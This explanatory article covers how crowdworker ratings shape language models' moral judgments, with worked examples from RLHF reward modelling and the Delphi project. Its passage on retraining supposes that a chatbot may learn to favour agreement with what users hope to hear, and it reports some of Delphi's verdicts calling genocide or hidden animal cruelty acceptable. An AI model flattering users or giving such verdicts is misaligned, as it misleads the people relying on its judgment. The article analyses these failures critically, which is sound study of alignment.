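# Crowdworkers and automated training in ethics tasks: how human ratings shape a model's moral judgments

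## What are raters asked to judge in an ethics task?

A large language model learns to write by predicting the next words in a very large body of text. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that, without further training, a model tends to reproduce the patterns of that text, including harmful ones. Developers therefore pay people to judge what the model writes, and they use the judgments to change how it writes. They usually do this through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a second model, the reward model, to score new outputs as those people would have, and then tune the first model to produce outputs that score highly.

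Crowdworkers are raters whom a developer recruits for small paid tasks through an online platform such as Prolific or Amazon's Mechanical Turk, usually not as employees. A rater's judgment of one item is called a label. Many labels have nothing to do with morality, such as whether a summary is accurate, but some do. In an ethics task, a model has to say whether something is right or acceptable, or give an answer that people will judge on moral grounds. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, says human labels should help most where people have intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to write down as a formula. Moral intuitions fit that description well.

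### A situation or an answer

Some ethics tasks describe a situation and ask people who, if anyone, did wrong. For *SCRUPLES*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) collected 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong, along with 626,714 verdicts from other members. One poster had shut the door on a salesperson before he could speak, and a friend thought this was rude. All seven people whose verdicts were recorded blamed the salesperson. The forum's members were volunteers, but Lourie and colleagues paid crowdworkers for a companion set of 10,000 paired actions. A model trained on such labels takes a description and outputs a verdict or a forecast of how people's verdicts would divide.

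With a chatbot, raters instead judge its replies to people who bring it a problem. In one invented example, a woman writes that her mother has dementia and keeps asking where the dog is. The dog is dead, and the woman wants to know whether she should say it is at the vet. Answer A is that the kind lie is acceptable, because the truth would make her mother grieve again every time she asks. Answer B is that the daughter must tell the truth, but gently. Seven of ten raters prefer answer A.

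The seven raters in ten who preferred A did not necessarily think the lie was acceptable. One of them may believe the lie is wrong and still prefer A, because B reads like a lecture and offers the daughter nothing to do this evening. One of the three who chose B may have no objection to the lie and just find B better written. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with the word "helpful", which to one rater means informative, to another emotionally supportive, and to a third something the user can act on. Unlike a verdict on a situation, which is more or less a moral judgment alone, a verdict on an answer mixes the moral judgment with views about tone, usefulness and style, which can't be separated afterwards from the label.

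### What a label keeps

Developers also choose the form in which a rater answers. In the dementia case, one and the same rater could leave any of these records:

| Form of label | What the rater might record |
|---|---|
| Category | Saying the dog is at the vet: acceptable |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | Answer A: 72. Answer B: 55 |
| Preference comparison | A is better than B |
| Breach of a named rule | Answer A breaks "do not encourage deception": yes |
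| Free-text reason | "She would lose the dog again every single evening" |

Categories are easy to count, but the judgments raters can express depend on which ones the developer offers. The forum that Lourie and colleagues used has five: the author is wrong, the other party is wrong, everybody is, nobody is, or the reader needs more information. In a sample of the data, the last three made up about 16% of verdicts. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used the same forum in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* but kept only the comments that put the poster plainly in the right or plainly in the wrong. This makes proportions simple to compare but leaves out shared blame and requests for more facts. With a yes-or-no form, a rater who wants to know how far the mother's illness has progressed must guess.

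A numerical scale lets raters record degrees of harm. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people on Prolific rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale and a question about trafficking children marked the top, and raters placed the other requests in between according to their own values. They disagreed most about requests from the middle of the scale up to the fairly harmful. Li and colleagues criticise the common harmful-or-harmless label because datasets built around it mostly contain clear cases and leave out the ones people disagree about.

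In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 participants talked with chatbots, often about values or controversial subjects, and scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each score as a number from 1 to 100 but hid it, so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores. Kirk and colleagues chose a slider because it captures how strongly someone prefers a reply, and because a researcher can turn ratings into a ranking but not the reverse. They concede that the task takes more thought, which adds noise to each person's scores. They also concede that scores compare less well between people than rankings do, so one rater's 60 may not mean the same as another's.

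On some scales, raters guess what other people think instead of giving their own view. Social-Chem-101, a 2020 collection of everyday moral situations reused in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), includes an estimate from 0 to 4 of how many people would agree with a judgment. A rater who finds the vet story indefensible could still put 3.

Raters who help train chatbots usually make preference comparisons. In 2022, Anthropic's crowdworkers saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one. Raters don't have to invent a score this way, but the label doesn't show how much better the chosen response is or whether both are bad. In one pair of actions from *SCRUPLES*, five crowdworkers had to say whether it was less ethical to tell a mother and grandmother to try to keep their toddler quiet in the library or to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled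 eggs. All five chose the library action, but the label doesn't show whether either action is wrong.

Asking raters to score answers rather than compare them can change which answer wins, as well as how much detail is recorded. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1971 psychology finding that people may choose A over B when they compare the two directly, yet give B the higher score on a scale.

Asking raters whether a model broke a specific rule narrows what they have to judge. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, an experimental chatbot from Google's laboratory DeepMind. One rule was "Do not make statements which are threatening". A rater tried to lure the chatbot into breaking a particular rule, then recorded whether it had. These labels identify exactly which rule was broken, but they miss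 faults that no rule covers. Glaese and colleagues also report that careful raters still sometimes disagreed over whether Sparrow had broken a rule.

Reasons in the rater's own words preserve the most information about a judgment. Russo and colleagues paired 51,776 verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas with people's explanations and sorted the values in those explanations. The ten most common values made up 35.2% of all mentions in the human reasons, against 81.6% in reasons that language models wrote for the same dilemmas. Comparing verdicts alone could not have revealed this difference. But analysing reasons is laborious, and Russo and colleagues needed a model to extract 3,783 different expressions of value and five people to help reduce them to 60. Even then, the standard training method would still require a numerical rating.

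### Whose standard the rater applies

If three of ten raters accept the spelling "recieve", a dictionary can show that they are wrong. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert draws a similar contrast between asking who the president of the United States is and asking which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, a question with no answer to look up. Moral items range between these extremes. Nearly everyone agrees on some of them, but Lourie and colleagues conclude from their anecdotes that people divide on others, and that reading more carefully does not resolve the disagreement. The dementia case looks like one of these divisive items. It may still have a correct answer, but developers have no established answer to check the raters against.

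*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to instruct raters. In descriptive labelling, the developer asks raters for their own views, as in a survey. In prescriptive labelling, the developer writes down one standard and asks raters to apply it, whatever they think of it themselves. Disagreement among raters in prescriptive labelling signals that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. In descriptive labelling, it may be what the developer wants to learn about, but it may also come from carelessness, and the developer can't tell which from the labels alone.

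Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter. They split 60 raters into three groups of 20 and asked each group to mark the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Instruction | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | 73.9% | 0.20 |
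| Does it meet the criteria? (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does it meet the criteria? (short definition only) | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The raw percentages overstate agreement in the first and last groups, since two people choosing between two labels will often agree by chance. A short definition did not improve agreement, and the raters who had only that seem to have relied on their own opinions. Detailed guidelines improved agreement a great deal. The second group's agreement of 0.78 reflects that its members read the same document and applied it in the same way. It is not evidence that they correctly identified hateful posts, because they would presumably have agreed about as well using a worse document.

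In practice, chatbot developers have mixed the two approaches. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT with the help of 40 contractors. The researchers acknowledged that the method fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly those contractors and themselves, and not to "human values" at large. Coyne notes that the researchers wrote the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room, whereas Anthropic for the most part let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Even so, Anthropic told them that lying isn't helpful. If the ten raters in the dementia case were given that instruction, several who would tell the lie about the dog themselves might well pick B, and the seven-to-three split could reverse without anyone changing their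 mind about the lie.

Coyne also finds that many instructions don't specify which standard raters should apply. InstructGPT's raters had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and a rater could reasonably wonder whether to judge this by company policy, community standards or their own conscience. If raters apply different standards, the developer combines answers to different questions.

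### One label, all the way round

Suppose the fourth of the ten raters is one of the seven who chose A. The loop begins when the developer uses the current version of the chatbot to generate two answers to the daughter's question. The rater then reads both and clicks on A.

Next, the developer combines her label with the other nine. Under a majority rule, the ten labels become a single record, "A beats B", which omits the three dissenting votes. The developer could instead record the split. Either way, the developer adds the record to thousands of others and trains the reward model on them until it gives higher scores to the sort of answer that raters preferred. Then the chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot towards those that scored well. Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on the preferences, without a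 separate reward model, but the raters do the same job.

Now a man asks the new version whether he may tell his father, who also has dementia, that the father's late wife is out shopping. No rater has seen this question. The chatbot leans towards the kind lie, partly because of a rater's click in the case about the dog. It is hard to predict how widely that click will affect the chatbot's answers, because the rater gave no reason for it. If the reward model has learned to favour such lies only when dementia is involved, the effect may be limited to similar cases. If it has learned to favour warmth, or agreement with what the user hoped to hear, the chatbot may become more likely to excuse lies to people whose minds are clear.

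The developer then collects new answers from the retrained chatbot and sends them to raters again. Ouyang and colleagues say that these steps can repeat continuously, although most of their comparisons came from models at an earlier stage of training. Glaese and colleagues trained Sparrow in a continuous cycle like this. In the second round, raters see only what the retrained chatbot writes. If both of its answers now recommend the vet story, a rater who believes in telling the truth can only choose the lie they find less objectionable.

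### What developers automate

Cost is one reason to automate part of the rating. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, which comes to nearly £16,000 for 1,500 people, or about 23 pence for each scored reply. That is affordable for a study but expensive for a training run. The number of ratings needed is a bigger obstacle. Li and colleagues needed 15,000 ratings to cover 150 requests with 100 raters each, and Röttger and colleagues reckon that a representative sample of opinion takes dozens if not hundreds of raters per item. Speed matters too, since tuning requires a score for each answer as the chatbot produces it, and developers can't pause to wait for human raters each time. For InstructGPT, raters ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the final tuning used another 31,000 without human labels because the reward model supplied the scores.

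Some developers have a language model, acting as a judge, produce the labels used to train the reward model. Coyne describes this as much cheaper and easier to scale than human feedback, and cites early studies in which it did about as well on benchmarks.

People still decide which questions to ask and which standard applies, and they write the rules or principles that an AI judge follows. They also still rate responses themselves. In September 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts and rate ChatGPT's replies.

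## How did Delphi turn crowd judgments into a model that judges?

Delphi is a language model that takes a short description of an action and returns a moral verdict. It returns "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for "killing a bear to save a child", and "it's wrong" again for "killing a bear to please a child". A team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released it in 2021 with a public website. Within about a year, people had typed in more than four million queries.

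In *Delphi*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) argued that a few abstract rules are not enough for a machine to judge everyday situations. "Thou shalt not kill" has exceptions, such as self-defence and killing mosquitoes, and you can't work out from a short list of axioms that interrupting a meeting is rude. They wanted the model to learn morality from a very large number of judged cases instead. Delphi learns to output the crowd's judgments directly, without a reward model, so it is easier than with a chatbot to see what the model learns from its raters.

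### The Commonsense Norm Bank

The team did not hire raters to produce the training data. They gathered judgments that crowdworkers had already made for other research projects, kept them as they were, and called the collection the Commonsense Norm Bank. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can machines learn morality?*, a revised account of the project, break it down by source:

| Source | What crowdworkers had done | Items |
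|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Written and classified rules of thumb about everyday situations | 1,449,134 |
| Moral Stories | Written short stories with a moral and an immoral action | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Frames | Marked social media posts as offensive or lewd | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | Supplied scenarios of one or two sentences with clear verdicts | 20,948 |

Delphi also learned to rank the actions in another 28,296 pairs from *SCRUPLES*. The team later moved the ranking task to an appendix because they did not intend people to use Delphi that way.

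Social Chemistry makes up 87% of the Norm Bank. Its raters read situations from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a collection of short stories, and wrote rules of thumb about them. Each rule pairs a judgment, such as "it's rude", with an action, such as "running the blender at 5am". The raters wrote 292,000 rules, and the Norm Bank holds about five items for each.

Software produced the extra items. For example, it paired the rule "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" with the answer "Yes, it's ok". It then reversed the rule to "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend" and paired that with "No, it's ok". It also took actions from the rules, turned them into questions and added the situations that had prompted the rules. It varied the grammar, punctuation and capital letters so that Delphi would treat "ate pizza" and "eating pizza" alike. The figure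 of 1.7 million that Jiang and colleagues give for the whole collection therefore counts phrasings, and people made far fewer judgments than that.

Some of the labels also came from sources other than moral judgments. For Moral Stories, crowdworkers were asked to write one moral and one immoral action, which Delphi's team then labeled good and bad. A single action could appear in the Norm Bank in six forms, as a statement or a question and with more or less background, always with the same label. For Social Bias Frames, raters had recorded whether a post was offensive or lewd. The team rewrote each post as the act of saying it, and labeled that act bad if the post was offensive.

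ETHICS includes only scenarios chosen to avoid disagreement, and it leaves out subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. Delphi therefore learned little from it about the cases where moral guidance is hardest to give.

The training data also contained mistakes. The team drew thirty training items at random to use as examples in a test of another model. In one of them, the question is whether being grateful for a gift is morally acceptable, and the answer is "It's bad".

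### Training on the judgments

The team started from Unicorn, a version of Google's T5-11B language model that researchers had already trained on common-sense questions. T5-11B has 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its outputs. The team chose Unicorn because moral verdicts often depend on knowing how the world works. For example, judging whether you may ask a child to touch a socket with a coin requires knowing what electricity does. But Unicorn helped very little. Accuracy on a simple good-or-bad label fell by only 0.2 points when the team started from plain T5-11B instead.

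During training, the model reads a situation *s* and assigns probabilities to possible answers. The procedure then adjusts the parameters to make *j*, the answer recorded in the Norm Bank, more probable. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, a critique of the project, write the quantity that such training presumably makes as small as possible as

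$$-\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(j_n \mid s_n)$$

where the sum runs over all N items. An item adds a large penalty if the model gave its recorded answer a low probability. Only the situation and the answer appear in the formula. The rater's reasons and identity do not. Suppose 70 of 100 raters call an action rude and 30 call it fine, and all 100 answers go into training. The penalty is then lowest when the model gives "rude" a probability of 0.7. So a model trained like this can keep a trace of disagreement in its probabilities, but someone who asks Delphi about the action sees one answer.

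That answer consists of a class, which is positive, negative, or "discretionary" (up to the individual), and a short phrase such as "it's understandable".

Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy with only 0.1% of the training items, roughly 1,400 of them, and 93.2% with the full set. The kind of item also mattered. A model trained only on bare actions, such as "speaking", reached 87.1%. Another model, trained on a set one-seventh the size that also included actions in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library", reached 89.7%.

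### What 92.8% measures

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues report in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) that Delphi's answers matched crowdworkers' judgments on 92.8% of unseen items from the Norm Bank. They report 60.2% to 79.5% for OpenAI's GPT models, which had no special training on the Norm Bank.

To grade Delphi, the team sampled 1,000 descriptions of situations and 1,000 yes-or-no statements. Three raters on Mechanical Turk judged whether each of Delphi's written answers was plausible, and the team used the majority's verdict. The team described no qualification test for these raters in the methods section and did not collect their age or gender. The raters accepted 91.2% of the answers about situations and 94.3% of the answers to statements, an average of 92.8%.

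Accepting an answer is a lower bar than giving the same answer unprompted. A rater who would have written "it's fine" can still accept "it's expected". The results for situations also show how much depends on the way of scoring:

| Model | Correct among good, discretionary and bad | Correct when good and discretionary count as one | Written answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 80.4% | 93.5% | 91.2% |
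| GPT-3, shown 30 examples | 49.9% | 68.9% | 83.9% |
| GPT-3, shown none | 41.7% | 52.3% | – |
| Always the commonest label | 40.6% | 66.1% | – |

Delphi misclassified about one situation in five when scored on all three classes. Most of those errors disappear when good and discretionary are merged into one class. Jiang and colleagues defend the merger because the boundary between the two is vague. They give the example of eating apples, which is a good thing to do but hardly has moral weight. Their defense seems fair for that example, but someone who wants to know whether an act is admirable or merely allowed can't expect Delphi to be right nine times out of ten.

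The 60.2% at the bottom of the GPT range is GPT-3's score without examples, and it was measured differently. Software identified the label to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability, and no human raters were involved. When the team showed GPT-3 thirty examples first and had raters grade its written answers, it scored 82.8%. On the same measure, Delphi led by ten points rather than thirty-three. Jiang and colleagues first made a similar comparison in October 2021, between 92.1% for Delphi and 52.3% for GPT-3 without examples, although they also reported 83.9% for GPT-3 at its best.

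Even the ten-point lead overstates how much better Delphi is than GPT-3 at moral judgment. Delphi had trained on 1.39 million items from the same datasets as the test, with the same templates and stock phrases, while GPT-3 had seen only thirty items. Some of GPT-3's failures look like trouble with the format. In response to "It's not okay to be rude to others in life", it produced "No, it's okay", where the Norm Bank's format calls for "Yes, it's not okay". A model that condemns rudeness in ordinary conversation could still get this item wrong.

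GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 79.4% and 79.5% without examples. GPT-4, the newest model in the comparison, dates from 2023. Developers have replaced it several times since, so these results show only how Delphi compared with models of its time.

The team also wrote 259 situations, adding or changing details step by step. Ignoring a friend's phone call is rude, but it may be fine if you have just had a fight. Delphi was right on 88.7% of these, compared with 75.4% for GPT-3 given three examples and 72.6% given thirty. This is better evidence that Delphi had learned something general, although the situations were still short phrases like those it was trained on.

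Outside such tests, Delphi's verdicts could change with details that should make no difference. Practising the drums at 12:00 or 12:15 in the afternoon was "okay", but at 12:30 it was "rude". Torturing a cat in secret was "cruel", but doing it "if others don't see it" was "okay". Delphi rated genocide as wrong, but as acceptable if it created jobs.

### Delphi+: selecting, rating and retraining

The website showed the team what people actually asked, and a good deal of it was missing from the Norm Bank. The team selected 78,131 of the users' queries for further work. About 13,000 concerned gender, 16,000 race and 30,000 other identities such as religion and nationality, and the rest were frequent general queries. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues described the selected queries as ones that Delphi got wrong, but their procedure suggests that Delphi got some of them right, because raters saw each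 query with Delphi's answer and corrected the answer only if they considered it wrong.

At least three raters judged each query, which gave the team about 200,000 question-answer pairs. When raters disagreed, the team kept all their answers instead of taking a majority vote as it had before, so that the new model, Delphi+, would learn from the range of opinion. The team then trained Delphi+ on these pairs and the Norm Bank together.

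To test whether this had reduced prejudice, they combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every departure from the Declaration as an error. Delphi made errors on 1.3% of the statements, or about 105, and Delphi+ on 0.7%, or about 55. Delphi+ was practically as accurate as Delphi on the Norm Bank.

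The gains were uneven. For groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people, errors fell from 6.1% to 2.0%. For disability they stayed at 0.4%, and for religion they rose from 0.2% to 0.4%, probably a difference of one or two prompts. Delphi had started with no errors on gender, so the test could not show whether the 13,000 queries about gender helped.

Changing the wording reduced errors more than retraining did. When the team inserted "should", as in "poor people should have the right to own property", the original Delphi's error rate dropped to 0.2%. Without "should", the sentence can be read as a claim about how the world is, and disagreeing with that claim is not obviously prejudice. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that some errors may come from misread language, but they count all errors as bias because they cannot easily separate misreading from bias.

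Delphi+ is still good evidence that developers can repair a weakness by finding the questions a model handles badly and paying for more labels on them, though someone has to notice the weakness first. The team also needed the Declaration, a standard from outside the crowd, to tell whether the new labels had helped. Showing raters the model's answer before they judge is also risky, because a hurried rater may just accept it.

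### The hybrid version: checking verdicts against rules

Adding more labels does not stop a model from giving contradictory verdicts, so Jiang and colleagues built a hybrid version of Delphi. It collects several verdicts on the same query, adds verdicts derived from written moral rules, and looks for the most consistent set. Their example is the query "mass genocide for greater good", which Delphi alone classed as neutral.

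In the hybrid version, GPT-3 rewords the query and a program splits it into parts. Delphi then judges each rewording and each part. For one query, it classed two rewordings of the full text and the phrase "mass genocide" as negative, and "achieve a greater good" as positive.

The written rules come from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who tried to set down the morality that most thoughtful people use without stating it. The team implemented ten of his principles, including those against killing, causing pain and deceiving. A separate model called COMET infers what an event involves, such as why someone might do it and what would follow. The program searches these inferences for terms connected with the rules. In the genocide case, it reached a negative verdict under both the rule about killing and the rule about impartiality.

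The program then draws a link between any two verdicts that clash. Two wordings of the same event should not receive different verdicts, for example. Finally, it decides which verdicts to keep by making this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{(i,j)} x_{ij}, \qquad x_{ij} \le 2 - x_i - x_j$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the program keeps verdict *i* and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the weight of that verdict. The second sum runs over the clashing pairs. The condition on the right lets $x_{ij}$ equal 1 only if the program drops at least one verdict in the pair. Keeping a verdict therefore adds its weight to the total, and breaking up a clash adds one point.

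Delphi's verdicts on the whole query and its rewordings have a weight of 3, while its verdicts on the parts and those from the rules have a weight of 1. A verdict is worth dropping when the number of kept verdicts it clashes with exceeds its weight, so two clashes are enough to remove a rule's verdict, but removing a verdict on the whole query takes four. The majority of the remaining verdicts gives the final answer, which was negative for the genocide query.

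The example does not show how much the rules contributed. Three of Delphi's five verdicts were negative, so rephrasing the question and taking the majority verdict would have been enough to overturn the bad answer. The rules make the result easier to inspect, since a developer can see which verdicts conflicted and change a rule or a weight.

The hybrid version was 3.7 points more accurate than Delphi on a set of difficult, morally charged queries from the website, but 2.0 points less accurate on ordinary items from the Norm Bank. Five raters judged each difficult query, and the majority verdict was treated as the correct answer. The team had added the rules to restrain a crowd's errors, but relied on another crowd to decide whether the rules had led to the right verdict. Jiang and colleagues do not endorse Gert's theory in particular, and note that a developer could use other rules.

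### A survey or a judge?

Talat and colleagues reject the whole task of training models to make moral judgments, and call such models unsafe "at any accuracy". They argue that even a perfectly accurate Delphi would reproduce what one population said at one time.

Part of Talat and colleagues' criticism concerns the data. Delphi's output for "Drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy" was "It's bad", but drinking it is unhealthy, not immoral. Its output for drinking coffee was "you shouldn't" both if you are pregnant and if you are Mormon, which mixes medical advice with a religious rule. The word "should" is also ambiguous. Whether you should do your homework can be a question about your wishes, your goals or the rules, and it is an ethical question only if it is about the rules. Talat and colleagues also doubt that a line of text can represent a situation. They cite an experiment in which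 people made different choices when they read a moral dilemma than when they acted in it in virtual reality.

These objections concern how well the 1.7 million items record moral opinion. A developer could address some of them by writing better items, for instance ones that separate health advice from moral verdicts.

The deeper disagreement is about whether Delphi describes moral opinion or prescribes behavior. Jiang and colleagues call it a descriptive model of what people think. Talat and colleagues reply that a verdict such as "it's wrong" prescribes how to act, whatever Delphi's makers intend. If the aim were to describe opinion, they say, the team should have compared Delphi with surveys and other established social science methods. They add that ethics develops through argument and dissent, which an average of existing opinions cannot replace, and that a model cannot be held accountable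 for its verdicts.

In their revised paper, Jiang and colleagues distinguish "people think abandoning babies is bad" from "abandoning babies is bad", and say that Delphi's outputs are statements of the first kind. They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has published people's moral opinions since 1981 without endorsing them. They accept that users may mistake Delphi for a moral authority, and warn against using it for advice or real decisions.

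The comparison with a survey is only partly convincing, because Delphi's answers don't include who was asked or how their opinions divided, as survey results would. They also take the same form as a person's own moral judgment. An output such as "about 70% of these raters would call this rude" would fit the team's description much better. Lourie and colleagues had already tried to forecast such splits from the *SCRUPLES* verdicts.

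Talat and colleagues also argue that conflicting judgments cannot add up to a coherent ethics. Jiang and colleagues have the stronger argument here, at least in principle, and they draw on the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls proposed finding the principles behind people's moral judgments by presenting many cases to many people and looking for patterns in their answers. Twenty years later he added that principles of justice should sometimes overrule a common judgment, just as a firm judgment should sometimes make us revise a principle. Philosophers call this process of mutual revision reflective equilibrium. It is meant for people whose starting judgments conflict, so the conflicts in the Norm Bank do not rule it out.

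But Delphi carries out only the first half of Rawls's method. It learns patterns from judgments, and nobody then asks the raters whether a principle would change their minds. Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi does not resolve contradictions as these theories require, and they present Delphi+ and the hybrid version as early steps towards the second half. Rawls's method also does not specify whose judgments should be the starting point.

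The judgments used to train Delphi came mostly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Fraser and colleagues (2022) probed the model for its moral principles and found that it mirrors the moral outlook of its raters. Delphi's answers about other countries fit that finding. For example, it classed eating with the left hand in India as "normal", although many people there consider it unclean. Delphi should mirror its raters if it is a kind of survey, provided that users know who the raters were. But people who take its answers as guidance are treating one group's outlook as everyone's.

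The team has also used Delphi to steer another model. A story generator produced five options for each next sentence, Delphi scored each version of the story, and the program kept the one with the best moral score. These scores were predictions of what American crowdworkers would approve of. Raters found the resulting stories more caring, fair and loyal than those from the same generator without Delphi, and about as well written.

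## How do ratings of a model's answers change its behaviour?

Delphi was trained on verdicts about actions, which are also what it produces. A chatbot's developer starts with less direct data, raters' comparisons of tens of thousands of answers, and the chatbot will go on to write millions more that no rater has seen.

In the dementia case, answer A accepts the kind lie about the dead dog, and answer B recommends telling the truth gently. Seven of ten raters prefer A.

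### From clicks to scores

A reward model's score for an answer is a single number. The raters never supplied such numbers. They only clicked on the better of two answers, so the developer needs a formula that connects scores with clicks. The usual one comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as the basis of the most common training objective for reward models:

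$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores, and the expression on the right is the logistic function, which converts the difference between them into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. If a half-trained reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.2, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73% probability that a rater will choose A.

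The reward model's prediction depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction as any other pair one point apart. A high score therefore doesn't show that an answer is good, only that raters are likely to prefer it to a lower-scoring answer to the same prompt. Glaese and colleagues partly got round this for Sparrow by letting raters mark a whole set of answers as poor and training the reward model to score such answers below zero.

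Next, the developer compares the prediction with what a rater did. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. A rater who clicked on A produces a loss of −ln 0.73, or 0.31. A rater who clicked on B produces a loss of 1.31, since the model had given that choice only 27%. For a whole dataset, *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) writes the quantity that training should make as small as possible as

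$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the answer that the rater preferred, $y^-$ the other answer, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over all comparisons.

In the dementia case, seven of the ten raters chose A and three chose B. At a gap of 1, the model gives A a probability of 0.73 and B a probability of 0.27. Each label for A pushes the gap up with a strength of 0.27, the probability given to B, and each label for B pushes it down with a strength of 0.73, the probability given to A. The upward pushes total 1.9 and the downward pushes 2.2, so training narrows the gap. They balance at a gap of 0.85, where the model gives A a probability of 70%, the same as the share of raters who chose it.

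This works only if the developer keeps all ten labels. If a majority vote has reduced them to "A beats B", no label reduces the gap, and it tends to grow throughout training. Often each comparison has only one label. Ouyang and colleagues sent most of their comparisons to a single rater to save money. A reward model trained that way gets one A or one B for the daughter's question, and can learn that raters are split only from what other raters chose in similar cases.

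The predictions can still be quite accurate. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares predicted choices with raters' actual choices. When Anthropic's researchers trained the reward model only on comparisons of helpfulness, the two matched very well. When they added comparisons of harmfulness, the model became slightly under-confident, meaning that raters' choices were a little more lopsided than it predicted. But this accuracy only concerns which answer raters will choose. A correct prediction that raters have a 70% chance of choosing A is evidence about whether the daughter ought to lie only to the extent that the raters' choices are.

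### What a single score leaves out

A 70–30 split can arise in different ways. All ten raters might find the two answers nearly equal, with each picking A seven times out of ten. Or seven might be certain that the lie is a kindness and three certain that it is a betrayal. The labels look the same in both cases, so the reward model learns the same gap of 0.85. Yet in the first case hardly anyone would mind which answer the chatbot gave, while in the second, three people in ten would think its advice was immoral.

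The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that all raters share one underlying preference, so it treats any disagreement between them as noise, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. Collecting more pairwise comparisons doesn't solve this problem. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that no finite set of pairwise choices can identify the different types of rater behind them. Raters have to rank at least three answers to make that possible.

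Developers could also ask raters how strongly they feel. Anthropic's interface did so, but its researchers used the answers only to discard comparisons marked with the weakest preference, and they weighted the rest equally. If one rater moderately preferred A and another chose B because they found A appalling, their two choices would cancel out.

A single score also can't represent preferences that run in a circle. If a third answer, C, suggests changing the subject and looking at old photographs, someone might prefer A to B because it is kinder, B to C because it answers the mother's question, and C to A because it involves no lie. No three scores can match all of these preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* says such cycles arise because different features of the answers dominate different comparisons. This seems likely to be common with moral questions, where kindness and honesty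 often compete.

### From scores to answers

If reinforcement learning pushed the chatbot towards high scores without limit, the chatbot would drift towards whatever text happened to score highest, including text unlike anything that raters had judged. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the version that Ouyang and colleagues used, training makes the average of this quantity as large as possible:

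$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

The first term is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. In the second term, $\pi$ is the probability that the tuned chatbot gives this answer, and $\pi_0$ is the probability that the starting model gives it. If tuning has made an answer twice as likely, the penalty is 0.69β. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) therefore calls the method KL-regularised.

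The weight β matters a great deal for what happens to disagreement. Assume, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the chatbot can give only answers A and B, that the starting model gave each half the time, and that training reaches the best possible result. The odds of A against B are then

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

With the gap of 0.85 that fits the ten raters, this gives:

| Weight of the penalty (β) | Share of answers that accept the lie |
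|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 98.6% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

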